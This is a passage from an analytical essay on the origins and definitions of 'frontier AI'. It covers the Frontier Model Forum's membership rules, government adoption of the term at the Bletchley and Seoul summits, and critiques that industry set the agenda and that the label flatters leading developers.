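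The Forum later replaced this definition. For purposes of membership, a frontier model is now a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months" on "a range of conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments". The capability assessments test for dangerous skills, such as helping to make weapons. The new wording was on the Forum's website by September 2024, so the Forum made the change within its first fourteen months.

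The Forum says it wanted a definition "intentionally more expansive" than the current state of the art, so as to include more organisations that could contribute to its work. The dates are compatible with the Forum having rewritten the definition to admit Amazon and Meta, but they don't show whether the new definition came before or after the two companies joined in May 2024.

The Forum also kept a looser meaning for general use. Just before the membership definition, it describes "frontier AI" as the state-of-the-art general-purpose models, a group that changes as the field progresses. A model eight months behind the leaders might therefore be a "frontier AI model" for membership without being "frontier AI" in the looser sense.

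Both definitions use the leading-edge sense of the term. The second uses tests for dangerous skills, but only to rank models. If every model were bad at designing weapons, the least bad would still rank first on a test of that skill.

### Three invented models

An example shows how the two definitions differ. Suppose that for some years the best model in wide use has scored 60 out of 100 on an agreed set of general tests. Three companies then release new models. Alder scores 70, Birch scores 80, and Cedar, released three months after Birch, also scores 80. No later model scores higher than 80.

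| Model | Widely deployed from | Score | Launch definition, compared with all existing models | Launch definition, compared with other models only | 12-month definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 January 2024 | 70 | Never once released | 1 January to 30 June 2024 | 1 January 2024 to 30 June 2025 |
| Birch | 1 July 2024 | 80 | Never once released | 1 July to 30 September 2024 | 1 July 2024 to 30 September 2025 |
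| Cedar | 1 October 2024 | 80 | Never once released | Never | 1 October 2024 to 30 June 2025 |

The launch definition required a frontier model to exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Once such a model is released, it becomes one of those existing models, and it can't exceed its own capabilities. Perhaps the founders meant only models still in development. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) interpreted the definition this way, describing frontier models as those "being developed" that "will exceed" the existing ones. But the membership rule required companies to *deploy* frontier models, so under this interpretation no company could have qualified, because a deployed model already exists.

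Under a more generous reading, a model only has to exceed every other model. Alder then counts as a frontier model for six months, until Birch overtakes it. Birch counts for three months, until Cedar matches it. Cedar never counts, because it never exceeds Birch. From October 2024 there is no frontier model, because the two best models are equally good.

Even this reading would have been awkward for the founders, because only OpenAI had both developed and deployed GPT-4, which most people in July 2023 thought was the most capable model. Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in the Bing search engine but hadn't developed it, and Google's and Anthropic's models were generally weaker. A defender could argue that a model might qualify by being the best at one thing, such as handling very long documents, because "capabilities" is plural, but the founders didn't say whether that was enough. They probably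 meant something like "at or near the state of the art", much as Shevlane and colleagues had two months earlier.

Under the 12-month definition, a model $X$ with score $s(X)$ is a frontier model on date $t$ if

$$s(X) > s(Y) \quad \text{for every other model } Y \text{ widely deployed by } t - 12 \text{ months}$$

Alder counts as a frontier model when it comes out because the only competitors that have been in wide use for a year score 60 or less. Birch overtakes it on 1 July 2024 but does not enter the comparison until it has also been in wide use for a year. Alder therefore remains a frontier model until the end of June 2025, a year after losing the lead.

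Cedar counts as a frontier model from its release, because Birch is then only three months old. It stops counting on 1 July 2025, when Birch reaches twelve months, because Cedar only equals Birch and does not outperform it. Birch counts for three more months, until Cedar has also been out for a year, so during that time the newer of two models with the same score is excluded. After that none of the three counts, and the frontier is empty until someone releases a better model. Replacing "outperforms" with "at least equals" would solve this. The flaw is small, because in practice exact ties across a range of tests must be rare and better models come out often.

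A follower does not have to match the leader to qualify. If Cedar had scored 75, it would have counted for the same nine months. The definition is mostly a test of whether a model is less than a year behind, which is close to the "thicker" frontier that Toner and Fist allowed for. By this test, Google and Anthropic would almost certainly have qualified in July 2023, since their models only had to beat what was in wide use in July 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

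This band gets wider as the field moves faster. Meserole told Congress that the best scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, were about 60% at the start of 2025, and that leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all scored about 80% a year later. A new model that scored 65% in early 2026 would have beaten the best models of a year earlier on that test, but trailed the leaders by about 15 points. The launch definition could not have lasted, because with three companies scoring so closely, at most one could have been strictly ahead.

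Two phrases in the later definition leave room for argument. "A range of" benchmarks does not specify which tests to use, or whether a model has to outperform others on every test or only on average. "Widely deployed" excludes any model that a company keeps for its own staff or a few chosen partners, so the twelve months never begin for that model and other models do not have to outperform it to count as frontier, however good it is.

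### What is circular about it, and what is not

The Forum is a case of *self-designation*, in which a group names itself with a term it also defines. A critic could object that the members wrote the definition of a frontier model, that their representatives oversee the body that decides which applicants meet it, and that the name presents them to the public as being at the frontier. On this view, "frontier developer" only means a company that the other frontier developers have accepted.

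The first claim is true, and the second and third are reasonable. But the conclusion does not follow, because the members don't control what the definition measures. The Forum sets the threshold and checks applications, but anyone with test scores and release dates can apply the 12-month definition to a model and get an answer that the Forum can't change. Outsiders do run such tests. Meserole's own evidence for the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Such tests could show that a company outside the Forum has a frontier model, or that a member no longer does. The Forum's published conditions for joining do not cover what happens to a member that falls behind.

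The members control where the line falls. The Forum has explained why it wanted a broad definition but not why it chose twelve months. With six months, Alder would have stopped qualifying at the end of 2024, and with eighteen it would have qualified until the end of 2025. The definition is mildly circular here, because the Forum had an idea of whom it wanted as members and drew the line partly to include them. A group that wanted to keep rivals out would have stayed with a definition that only one model at a time could meet.

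The conditions on safety are harder for an outsider to check. Anyone can see whether a company has published guidelines, but whether its review process might really delay a release is a matter of judgement, and the people overseeing that judgement work for the applicant's competitors. The Forum could unfairly exclude a capable company more easily through these conditions than through the definition. The name "Frontier Model Forum" is slightly misleading about the membership, because a company must not only be capable enough but also accept the Forum's view of the risks, satisfy the existing members about safety and agree to pay for at least three years.

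Three of the founders have since planned a second body with "frontier" in its name. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would be modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, and would set standards for testing AI models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors.

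FINRA is also a useful comparison for the Forum. Like the Forum, it has its own entry standards and rules, but American brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. Membership in the Forum is voluntary, and no agency approves its definition. These differences matter less for a body that publishes advice than they would for one that certified auditors. The three companies had at first wanted federal oversight for the new authority, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Stan also listed Nick Clegg among recent critics of industry self-policing. Clegg had welcomed Meta's entry into the Forum in 2024, when he was the company's president of global affairs.

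### What the Forum does, and who is outside it

The Forum's work has narrowed since the launch. Its three current mandates are good practice and standards, the science of safety, and information sharing, and they no longer include climate change or cancer detection. It concentrates on severe risks to public safety and security, particularly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The Forum thus uses the leading-edge sense of "frontier" to choose its members, although most of its projects address concerns that belong to the danger sense.

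The Forum's list of publications has only one issue brief from 2023, an explanation of "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). By the end of July 2026, there were 18 briefs and five longer technical reports. Many of these deal with biology, cybersecurity or "frontier AI frameworks", the Forum's term for the documents in which companies set out how they will manage severe risks.

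In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, attacks on them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The founders had promised channels that would also connect companies with governments and others. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* still describes that wider mandate, although the agreement is between the member firms.

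The founders and several philanthropists also set up a $12 million AI Safety Fund in late 2023. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One project it supported was the Virology Capabilities Test, which an outside group, SecureBio, developed. The test has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research and is the sort of "high-risk capability assessment" that the 12-month definition relies on.

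The Forum's most recent project is a scale for rating how serious it is when someone bypasses a model's safeguards against cyberattacks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) covered it on 10 November 2026. In the Forum's announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, staff of five member companies praised the scale. None were from Meta, but this is hardly evidence that Meta has left the Forum.

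In June 2026, Meserole named the same six members that the Forum had in May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta was not a member when the Forum launched. Late in 2023 it started a separate alliance with IBM, and ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* noted that the alliance's list of members did not include Google, Microsoft, Anthropic or OpenAI. Meta joined the Forum about five months later.

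xAI, Elon Musk's company and now part of SpaceX, is the Forum's largest American absentee and has never been a member. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI and also trains models, is not a member either. Both took part in a White House meeting on frontier AI safety in September 2026, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Microsoft and Amazon also attended but did not sign the resulting accord. An official who wanted a list of frontier developers would therefore get different names from the accord, which xAI and Nvidia joined, than from the Forum, whose members include Microsoft and Amazon.

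No Chinese developer, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, has joined the Forum. The best Chinese models are some months behind the American leaders, but a model less than a year behind generally still qualifies as frontier under the Forum's 12-month definition. By that definition, some frontier models probably come from companies outside the Forum.

None of the published conditions mentions nationality, but it is hard to imagine a Chinese company signing the information-sharing agreement while the Forum's director warns Congress about hackers linked to China and about "foreign rivals" who copy American models by training on those models' answers. Export controls might also be an obstacle. The Forum has announced the companies it admitted but no applications or refusals, so it is possible that neither xAI nor any Chinese developer has applied.

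## How governments adopted the word, and the complaint that industry set the agenda

The White House used "frontier" in an official text five days before the Frontier Model Forum was announced. On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the text. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Examples of that frontier were GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2.

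This is a strict form of the leading-edge sense, without the danger condition that the July paper had introduced two weeks earlier. The commitments targeted models *beyond* the frontier, so nothing on the market that day qualified, although Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, described the commitments as explicitly targeting frontier models. CNAS (2023), the think tank where two of the July paper's co-authors worked, pointed out that a new model that only equalled GPT-4 would not qualify either, and that narrow systems probably wouldn't.

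The companies also promised to "establish or join a forum" for sharing standards on "frontier AI safety", and four of the seven launched the Frontier Model Forum the following week.

In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the scope to cover any model more powerful than the best its own developer had produced. Suppose the industry's best model scores 80 on some test and a smaller company's best scores 50. If the smaller company releases a model that scores 60, the September commitments apply to it but the July ones do not. The change was presumably meant to accommodate companies well behind GPT-4, whose promises about particular models would otherwise have applied to nothing. The September text dropped the phrase "industry frontier", though the companies still promised to work on "frontier AI safety".

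### Two British definitions in eight weeks

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Its remit was mostly economic, according to insideHPC's *UK Announces £100M for AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023). The taskforce was to build "sovereign" capability and bring foundation models into public services, with the first pilots due within six months, and also to make Britain a "standard bearer for AI safety". Safety had become more prominent by that June, when the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. Its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, put "vital AI safety research" first.

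On 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its first progress report gave "potentially significant frontier risks" as the reason (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). UKTN (2023), a technology news site, reported the accompanying definition: highly capable foundation models with possible dangerous capabilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". GovAI had used the same twenty words in the same order in its July summary of the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, as Making Science Public noticed at the time. The British government had therefore adopted the danger sense, in wording that came from a research group whose paper had co-authors from AI laboratories.

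By the end of October the UK government was using a different definition, which no longer mentioned danger. Its *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the meeting it was about to host at Bletchley Park, defined frontier AI as versatile general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This wording closely resembles the Frontier Model Forum's launch definition but adds "match or", which allowed released models to qualify. Read literally, the Forum's wording had excluded them. Officials acknowledged that they had built on definitions used by "various civil society and corporate actors", but did not name any.

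*Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*, a discussion paper for the summit, applied the definition to specific models. It counted the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as frontier AI, which the July paper had left unclear. It excluded the image generator DALL·E 3 as too narrow, although DALL·E 2 had been on the White House's list.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union agreed on 1 November, keeps "match or exceed" but adds "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The July paper had deliberately excluded such systems, including the model that designed toxic molecules. The grammar of the addition is poor. Read literally, it requires a narrow system to match the most advanced models too, and it is hard to say how a model that designs toxic molecules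 would match GPT-4.

The governments refer to danger again later in the declaration, where they assign a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to developers of systems that are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful". Shevlane and colleagues had written in May of the "special responsibility" of frontier developers.

The Taskforce kept its new name for only eight weeks. On 2 November, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee that it was becoming the AI Safety Institute (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). She described the institute's subject as "advanced AI safety".

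### Seoul and after

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, quotes its definition, which is nearly the same as the one in the Bletchley introduction but covers "models or systems" and drops the word "today's". A "system" includes the software around a model, such as a program that lets it browse the web. Dropping "today's" fixed a small defect, since someone reading a 2023 document in 2026 could take "today's most advanced models" to mean those of 2023, which many later models surpass. The Seoul definition also omits the narrow systems that Bletchley had added.

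In Seoul, twenty organisations promised to publish a safety framework focused on "severe risks". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on international institutions for AI, quotes a plan, also from Seoul, in which ministers said they would work with companies and others to define the capabilities that "could pose severe risks". The July paper's definition had combined a model's rank with its danger. After Seoul, a model counted as "frontier" based on its rank alone, and governments and companies still had to work out what would make it dangerous.

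The Seoul agenda was broader than Bletchley's. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) lists the summit's subjects as safety, innovation and inclusivity, all "in regard to 'frontier AI'". Wilhelm writes that speakers at the February 2025 Paris summit emphasised AI's benefits over its risks, which disappointed some civil society groups.

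By then the word was moving from summit texts into statutes. In 2025 California passed the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which bases its definition on a compute threshold. The European Union, however, kept "general-purpose AI" for its code of practice. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a single document on how it meets both sets of rules, titled the "Frontier Governance Framework". Since September 2026 American federal agencies have been under instructions to call all AI "Super Intelligence", so governments still have no common official vocabulary.

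### The complaint as an argument

Jack Stilgoe, who was to take part in the Bletchley summit himself, had argued in July 2023 that Britain could use it to lead on regulation. In October he wrote that the government had instead "let the AI industry set the agenda", and gave the origin of "frontier AI" as evidence. Making Science Public quotes his verdict that the risks on the programme were "mostly imaginary", and that people's "actual hopes and fears" deserved the time. His argument can be set out in steps:

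1. AI companies supplied the term "frontier AI".
2. The term fixed what the summit would discuss.
3. That scope left out harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions, unfair treatment at work and surveillance.
4. So the companies, through their term, decided which harms governments would attend to.

More than 100 organisations and individuals made a related complaint in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on 30 October. The Trades Union Congress (TUC) and two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group, organised the letter. Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO, among others, signed it. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes it at length. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" preoccupied with the remote risks of systems "built by the very same corporations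 who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted it to deal with people being fired by algorithm, refused loans because of their postcode, or subjected to biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing.

The letter puts "frontier" in quotation marks but makes no claim about who coined the term. Its main complaint is about who attended. Kate Bell of the TUC said that "tech bros and politicians" should not be the only people to shape AI's future. This objection is stronger than Stilgoe's because it doesn't depend on who coined the term.

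Some civil society groups did attend the summit, and twelve of those organisations and individuals issued their own statement on 1 November, CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). They asked for enforcement of existing laws first, and for research independent of the industry. They also wrote that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework". Hogarth had been using the homework image since September, but only for the marking. He thought the state needed its own experts so that it would not have to rely on companies' tests of their own models. The dispute is over "assign", since a government can test models very strictly and still let companies decide what the tests cover.

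One signatory, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, employed Jess Whittlestone, a contributor to the July paper. So there was at least some overlap between the people who worried about frontier models and the people who wanted action on existing harms.

### Did the companies choose the scope?

The first step is partly true. OpenAI did not coin the phrase, but staff of several companies helped to define it, and the British and industry texts are too similar for coincidence. However, the definition closest to the companies' own doesn't mention danger, which is a problem for the critics. The Frontier Model Forum and the summit's introduction both defined frontier models by how they rank against other models, a definition that would have suited a conference on productivity equally well.

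Similar wording shows that officials copied a definition, but they may have chosen the subject first and then looked for a name. The dates favour this order. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, dates Sunak's announcement of the summit to June 2023, a month before the July paper and the Forum. He said then that he wanted Britain to be the home of "global AI safety regulation". The Taskforce also had its safety role in June, under its old name. The best-known definition therefore came too late to have caused the choice of subject, although laboratory staff could still have influenced it, since the paper on extreme risks came out in May.

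The summit's scope also had supporters who wanted rules that would have cost the leading AI companies a great deal. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on extinction risk, called the focus on frontier systems "crucial". It also proposed that the summit agree in principle to limit the further scaling of AI, and that developers should have to prove very advanced systems safe before building them.

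Hogarth's appearance before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September provides the most direct evidence of how officials chose their priorities (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Baroness Harding observed that the Taskforce's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and asked whether the Taskforce was concentrating on risks at the expense of opportunities. Hogarth called it "a sequencing challenge". He said that "people inside the frontier community" had begun to point to dangers in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that he had chosen to deal with national security first and build up other work in parallel.

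This is the best evidence the critics have. Hogarth had just explained that private companies had driven most of the frontier in the past decade, so a "frontier community" must include many of their employees. His department was also poorly placed to judge such warnings itself. When he arrived in June, it employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience and had paused a PhD to take the job. Officials with so little in-house expertise will rely on outside experts, many of whom in this field worked for the companies.

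But Hogarth was describing advice about risks, and advice can be sound even when it comes from an interested party. He also had other sources. Three of the seven members of his advisory board were national security officials, including the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and such officials may well ask for a summit about weapons and cyberattacks without prompting from AI companies. None of the seven represented an AI company, though Paul Christiano had once worked at OpenAI. Hogarth himself had invested in AI companies, and told the peers that he had agreed with the department's most senior civil servant to sell the holdings that conflicted with his role.

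His evidence also concerned the Taskforce more than the summit, although Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, was vice-chair of the Taskforce's board to connect the two. The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a written ministerial statement, covers the summit itself. It reports that the government began formal talks with countries and "a number of frontier AI organisations" on 4 September, and had published the summit's five objectives as part of that process. The objectives built on "initial stakeholder consultation". The minister did not name the stakeholders, though knowing who they were would do more to settle whether industry set the agenda than any comparison of definitions.

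Companies also disagreed about the summit's focus, and some thought it put them at a disadvantage. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British developer that releases its models openly, told the same committee that ministers should invest well beyond frontier models, which he said came from "two, three or maybe four companies" around San Francisco.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than Stilgoe's. People at the leading companies helped persuade officials that certain risks were urgent, and officials who were already concerned about security then adopted the industry's term because it was convenient.

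### What the scope left out

The organisers narrowed the summit in two ways. The definition of "frontier" limited which systems were under discussion. The introduction also limited the main risks to misuse, such as help with biological attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems, but this second limit did not come from the word "frontier".

| Case | Frontier model under the summit's definition? | One of the two main risks? |
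|---|---|---|
| Simple software that selects workers for dismissal | No | No |
| Face recognition for police surveillance | No | No |
| A leading chatbot that writes biased job references | Yes | No |
| A leading chatbot that helps to plan a cyberattack | Yes | Yes |

Most of the examples in the open letter resemble the top two rows, so the critics are right that a summit on "frontier AI" was bound to push them aside. But the biased chatbot is a frontier model, and it was a secondary matter only because officials had decided so. The White House's commitments of July 2023 show that they could have kept the word "frontier" and decided otherwise. Those commitments applied to models beyond the "industry frontier", and the companies promised to test them for bias and discrimination as well as for biological and cyber risks.

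The boundary between the rows also moves. The British discussion paper noted that many smaller firms were building products on top of frontier models. Once an employer's dismissal software runs on a leading chatbot, the top and third rows begin to overlap.

The Bletchley summit acknowledged harms other than frontier risk but did little more about them. In the declaration, governments listed fairness, bias, privacy and human rights and called them all "critically important". CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* lists the spread of AI through society, with its risks of discrimination and lost jobs, as one of four categories that delegates discussed. According to the UK government (2023), governments and companies also included "societal risks" when they agreed on 2 November to test new models together. But the declaration's agenda for future work was about frontier risk.

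Stilgoe's phrase "mostly imaginary" also needs qualifying. Hogarth reminded the peers that the WannaCry ransomware attack had cost the health service £90 million and disrupted more than 80 of its trusts. WannaCry did not involve language models, so it is not evidence that AI would make such attacks worse, but it does show that "national security" harms can affect ordinary patients. American Vice President Kamala Harris made the opposite point in London on the summit's first day, when she asked whether losing health cover because of a faulty algorithm was not "existential" for a pensioner.

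The government argued in its defence that a meeting needs a limited subject. It planned for around 100 participants over two days, and wrote that other bodies, including the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process, were already dealing with bias, misinformation and automation. The Centre for Future Generations' *The Bletchley Declaration and the safety of frontier AI* adds that frontier models deserved separate treatment because even their developers do not understand how they reach decisions, though it warns against neglecting older systems. One of its examples of present danger, a self-driving car that endangers other road users, instead supports the wider agenda, because such a car is not a general-purpose model.

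It is fair to defend a two-day meeting by pointing to its limited subject. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) makes the same case for the later summits, arguing that smaller groups reach results more effectively and need not duplicate other bodies' work, but it proposes pairing the small group with a second track open to more participants. The nearest equivalent at Bletchley was an unofficial event, the AI and Society Forum, held in London the day before the summit according to the plan Rachel Coldicutt announced in *AI Safety is a Social Problem* (2023). Coldicutt regards AI safety as mainly "an issue of power and influence".

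The claim that other bodies were already dealing with the remaining harms has two weaknesses. First, CSIS names nine countries at Bletchley, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, that belonged to none of the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. Bletchley was unusual in including them, so they could have discussed bias and surveillance with richer countries there. Second, the government pointed to its white paper on AI regulation as the proper place to address such harms at home. But it had told the UK Parliament in September that it would delay its response to the white paper's consultation until after the summit, so that it could take account of the results.

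Defenders can also point out that Anderljung and colleagues wanted some of their safety standards applied to existing systems too. CNAS likewise wrote that regulating narrow systems would be important. This shows that the people who promoted the term did not want to ignore everything else, but it is a poor defence of the summit, whose organisers still gave narrow systems and present harms a minor place.

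### Who has their hands on the wheel

Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues make a version of this complaint in *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest* without relying on the word's origins. They note that the politicians behind the 2023 initiatives spoke of humanity at a crossroads, then produced voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and "light-touch" safety institutes. They think such talk should have raised harder questions about who sets the agenda for frontier AI, who controls the means of producing it, and who benefits. They argue for treating the technology as a global public utility under democratic control.

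This argument is in tension with Stilgoe's, because weak measures did little harm if the risks were mostly imaginary, and a problem that needed much stronger measures was worth a summit. A critic can hold both views only by saying that the summit addressed the wrong problem and would have responded too weakly even to the right one.

Adding discussion of bias to the programme would not have satisfied Leslie and colleagues, because the same companies would still have owned the models. But the voluntary texts they cite as evidence could have resulted from companies capturing the process or from the need for 28 countries, including the United States and China, to agree on every sentence.

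The complaint continued after the summit. In a September opinion article for ScheerPost, Scott (2026) called "frontier AI" the industry's term. He warned that the government-backed management proposed in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that AI company employees had published that July, could make a small circle of companies "indispensable to defining the dangers" and to writing the rules. Hogarth had seen much the same difficulty in 2023 and responded by hiring researchers into government so that it could test the models itself. This testing was possible only because Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had agreed to give the researchers access.

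## The charge that the word flatters the leading developers

If officials come to see a few companies as indispensable, as Scott feared, the companies' name may have helped. "Frontier developer" sounds better than "large AI company", and some critics think the word is a compliment that the leading firms pay themselves. Their charge has three premises:

1. To call a model "frontier" is to praise it.
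2. The leading developers apply the word to themselves.
3. The praise brings them customers, investors or standing with officials.

The first two premises concern language and are fairly easy to check. The third concerns the compliment's effect, and it could be false even if the other two are true, because a flattering label may not persuade anyone.

### The critics behind each premise

The Oxford English Dictionary's definition of the adjective includes "pioneering, innovative", which supports the first premise. In an article for Jacobin, also published on Schneier on Security, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier attribute the appeal of frontiers to what they "seem to promise", which is growth that costs nothing. For AI, the promise is free labour, which they say "makes for a good sales pitch". They are writing about AI as a whole, though, more than about the label for its leading models.

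Keller's *Beyond the Buzz* (2024) makes a broader complaint that touches all three premises. He argues that companies define most of the vocabulary of AI, that the terms have a "not-quite-proven positive valence", and that policymakers who lack the time to check them repeat them in speeches and hearings. He points to a series of closed US Senate meetings in late 2023, where the most prominent speakers came from industry and had an interest in "defining the terms of the discussion". He doesn't discuss "frontier"; his examples are "artificial general intelligence" and "emergent capabilities".

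Users of the word who cite a critic tend to cite Helfrich (2024), whose paper *The harms of terminology* calls in its subtitle for rejecting "so-called 'frontier AI.'"

Leading developers do use the word for themselves. Four of them put it in the name of their industry body, and Schuett lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have adopted it. But governments and think tanks also call these companies frontier developers.

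For the third premise, the fullest list of supposed benefits is in *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), which maps the disagreements in the AI debate. According to this list, talk of existential risk (the risk that AI will wipe out humanity or do something comparably bad) makes a company's products seem powerful and sophisticated, encourages investment, and lets a small group of executives dominate the discussion of regulation. It also draws attention away from awkward legal questions about copyright and surveillance. These claims are about warnings, however, and a company could issue all of them without using the word "frontier".

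### Warnings as advertisements

The idea that a warning about a technology can also serve as praise comes from Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech. In a 2021 essay he introduced the term *criti-hype*, which *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) explains as criticism that "both needs and feeds the hype". The critic accepts a seller's claims about how powerful a product is and warns the public of the harm it could do. This feeds the hype because the warning repeats the seller's claims, which gives the seller free publicity. The critic also needs those claims, because there would be little reason to warn about a product that barely works.

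*To Be, Or Not To Be?* applies the idea of criti-hype to software that supposedly detects people's emotions. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, which the paper calls "a wishful worry". Criti-hype nearly led the drafters to address the wrong problem, but campaigners got them to deal with harms that the software was actually causing.

Vinsel was criticising critics, but others have turned his point against the companies. Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, with Vinsel as the guest, presents ruin by technology as something people warn you about "when they're selling something". In Scientific American, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna accuse corporate laboratories of using "fearmongering terminology" and weak research to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios. *Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand,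 Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024) counts excitement about AI's risks, as well as its opportunities, as part of the hype. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* asks whether people who sincerely worry about AI risk might be adding to the problem by how they describe the technology.

If this is right, the danger sense of "frontier" flatters as much as the leading-edge sense does. Suppose a company warns that its next model might help someone make a biological weapon. A drug company that believes the warning learns that the model is very good at biology, and may want to buy access.

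*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) reports the suspicion that Elon Musk in particular warned about AI to increase sales. It responds that Musk gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made the accusation. The donation is some evidence that Musk was sincere, but it doesn't weaken Vinsel's argument, because a warning can advertise a product just as well when it is sincere.

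A better reply is that some of the warnings have come true. Criti-hype depends on an inflated claim. By 2026, according to Third Way, the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI were so good at attacking and defending computer systems that the companies restricted them to selected organisations, to give those organisations time to fix their software. A warning about cyberattacks now describes something the models can do. Restricting a product also means turning customers away, at least for a while, which is an expensive way to advertise. (A cynic could answer that exclusivity sells.)

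Vinsel's complaint has also lost some of its force because so many people now use language models every day. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his 2024 criticism of scholars who deplore technology's harms in public but choose to study hyped inventions that hardly anyone uses yet. That was a fair description of much writing about language models in 2021, but it fits such writing poorly now.

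### What companies sell as "frontier"

Companies also use the word in advertising, where it need not carry either of its policy senses. In its slogan, Mistral, a French developer, promises customers "frontier AI" in their own hands. Mistral is using the word in its leading-edge sense, to tell customers that its models are among the best. The danger sense would not fit, because Mistral would then be offering the public something that might severely threaten public safety.

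Microsoft uses "Frontier Firm" in a third sense, for a business that has reorganised its work around teams of people and AI agents. A bank or a retailer could qualify without training a model, so the phrase flatters Microsoft's customers.

Amazon uses "frontier agents" for agents that can work on a task for hours or days with little supervision. The name suggests the leading edge, but the defining feature is how independently the agents work. An agent could meet that standard and still be worse than its rivals, so strictly this use also fits neither sense of "frontier".

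OpenAI's "Frontier" is a platform on which businesses build and manage AI agents. The brand name has no criteria to meet, so OpenAI could keep using it even if every model on the platform fell behind.

None of the four uses the danger sense. This is decent evidence for the first premise, because marketing departments choose names they expect people to like. It is much weaker evidence for the third, because it shows only what the companies hope the word will do.

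Market researchers have adopted the word too. In 2024 the research firm Forrester compared "AI foundation models for language", but its newer category has "frontier" in the name. *Introducing Frontier AI Model Platforms* presents this category to corporate buyers. The label flatters the vendors included, and it comes from an outside firm whose judgement many buyers trust. But Forrester also tells those buyers that "raw capability predicts little about enterprise success". It notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have launched billion-dollar ventures to place engineers inside customers' businesses, which suggests that a reputation for having the best model is not enough to succeed with those customers.

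The label may still impress some buyers. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) argues that many organisations buy more capability than their task requires, and cites a figure of 56% for those that commit to large workloads without assessing total cost. It recommends that buyers fix the requirement first, ask whether they need AI at all, and then pick the smallest model that will do. A buyer who did this would have little use for the word "frontier", which describes how a model compares with other models, not whether it suits the job. But the 56% figure shows carelessness about cost, and these buyers might well have overspent on a model without the label.

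### Does a name change how people judge a system?

The third premise is partly a psychological claim, and psychologists can test it by giving people the same system under different names. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two such experiments with English speakers recruited online, most of them British.

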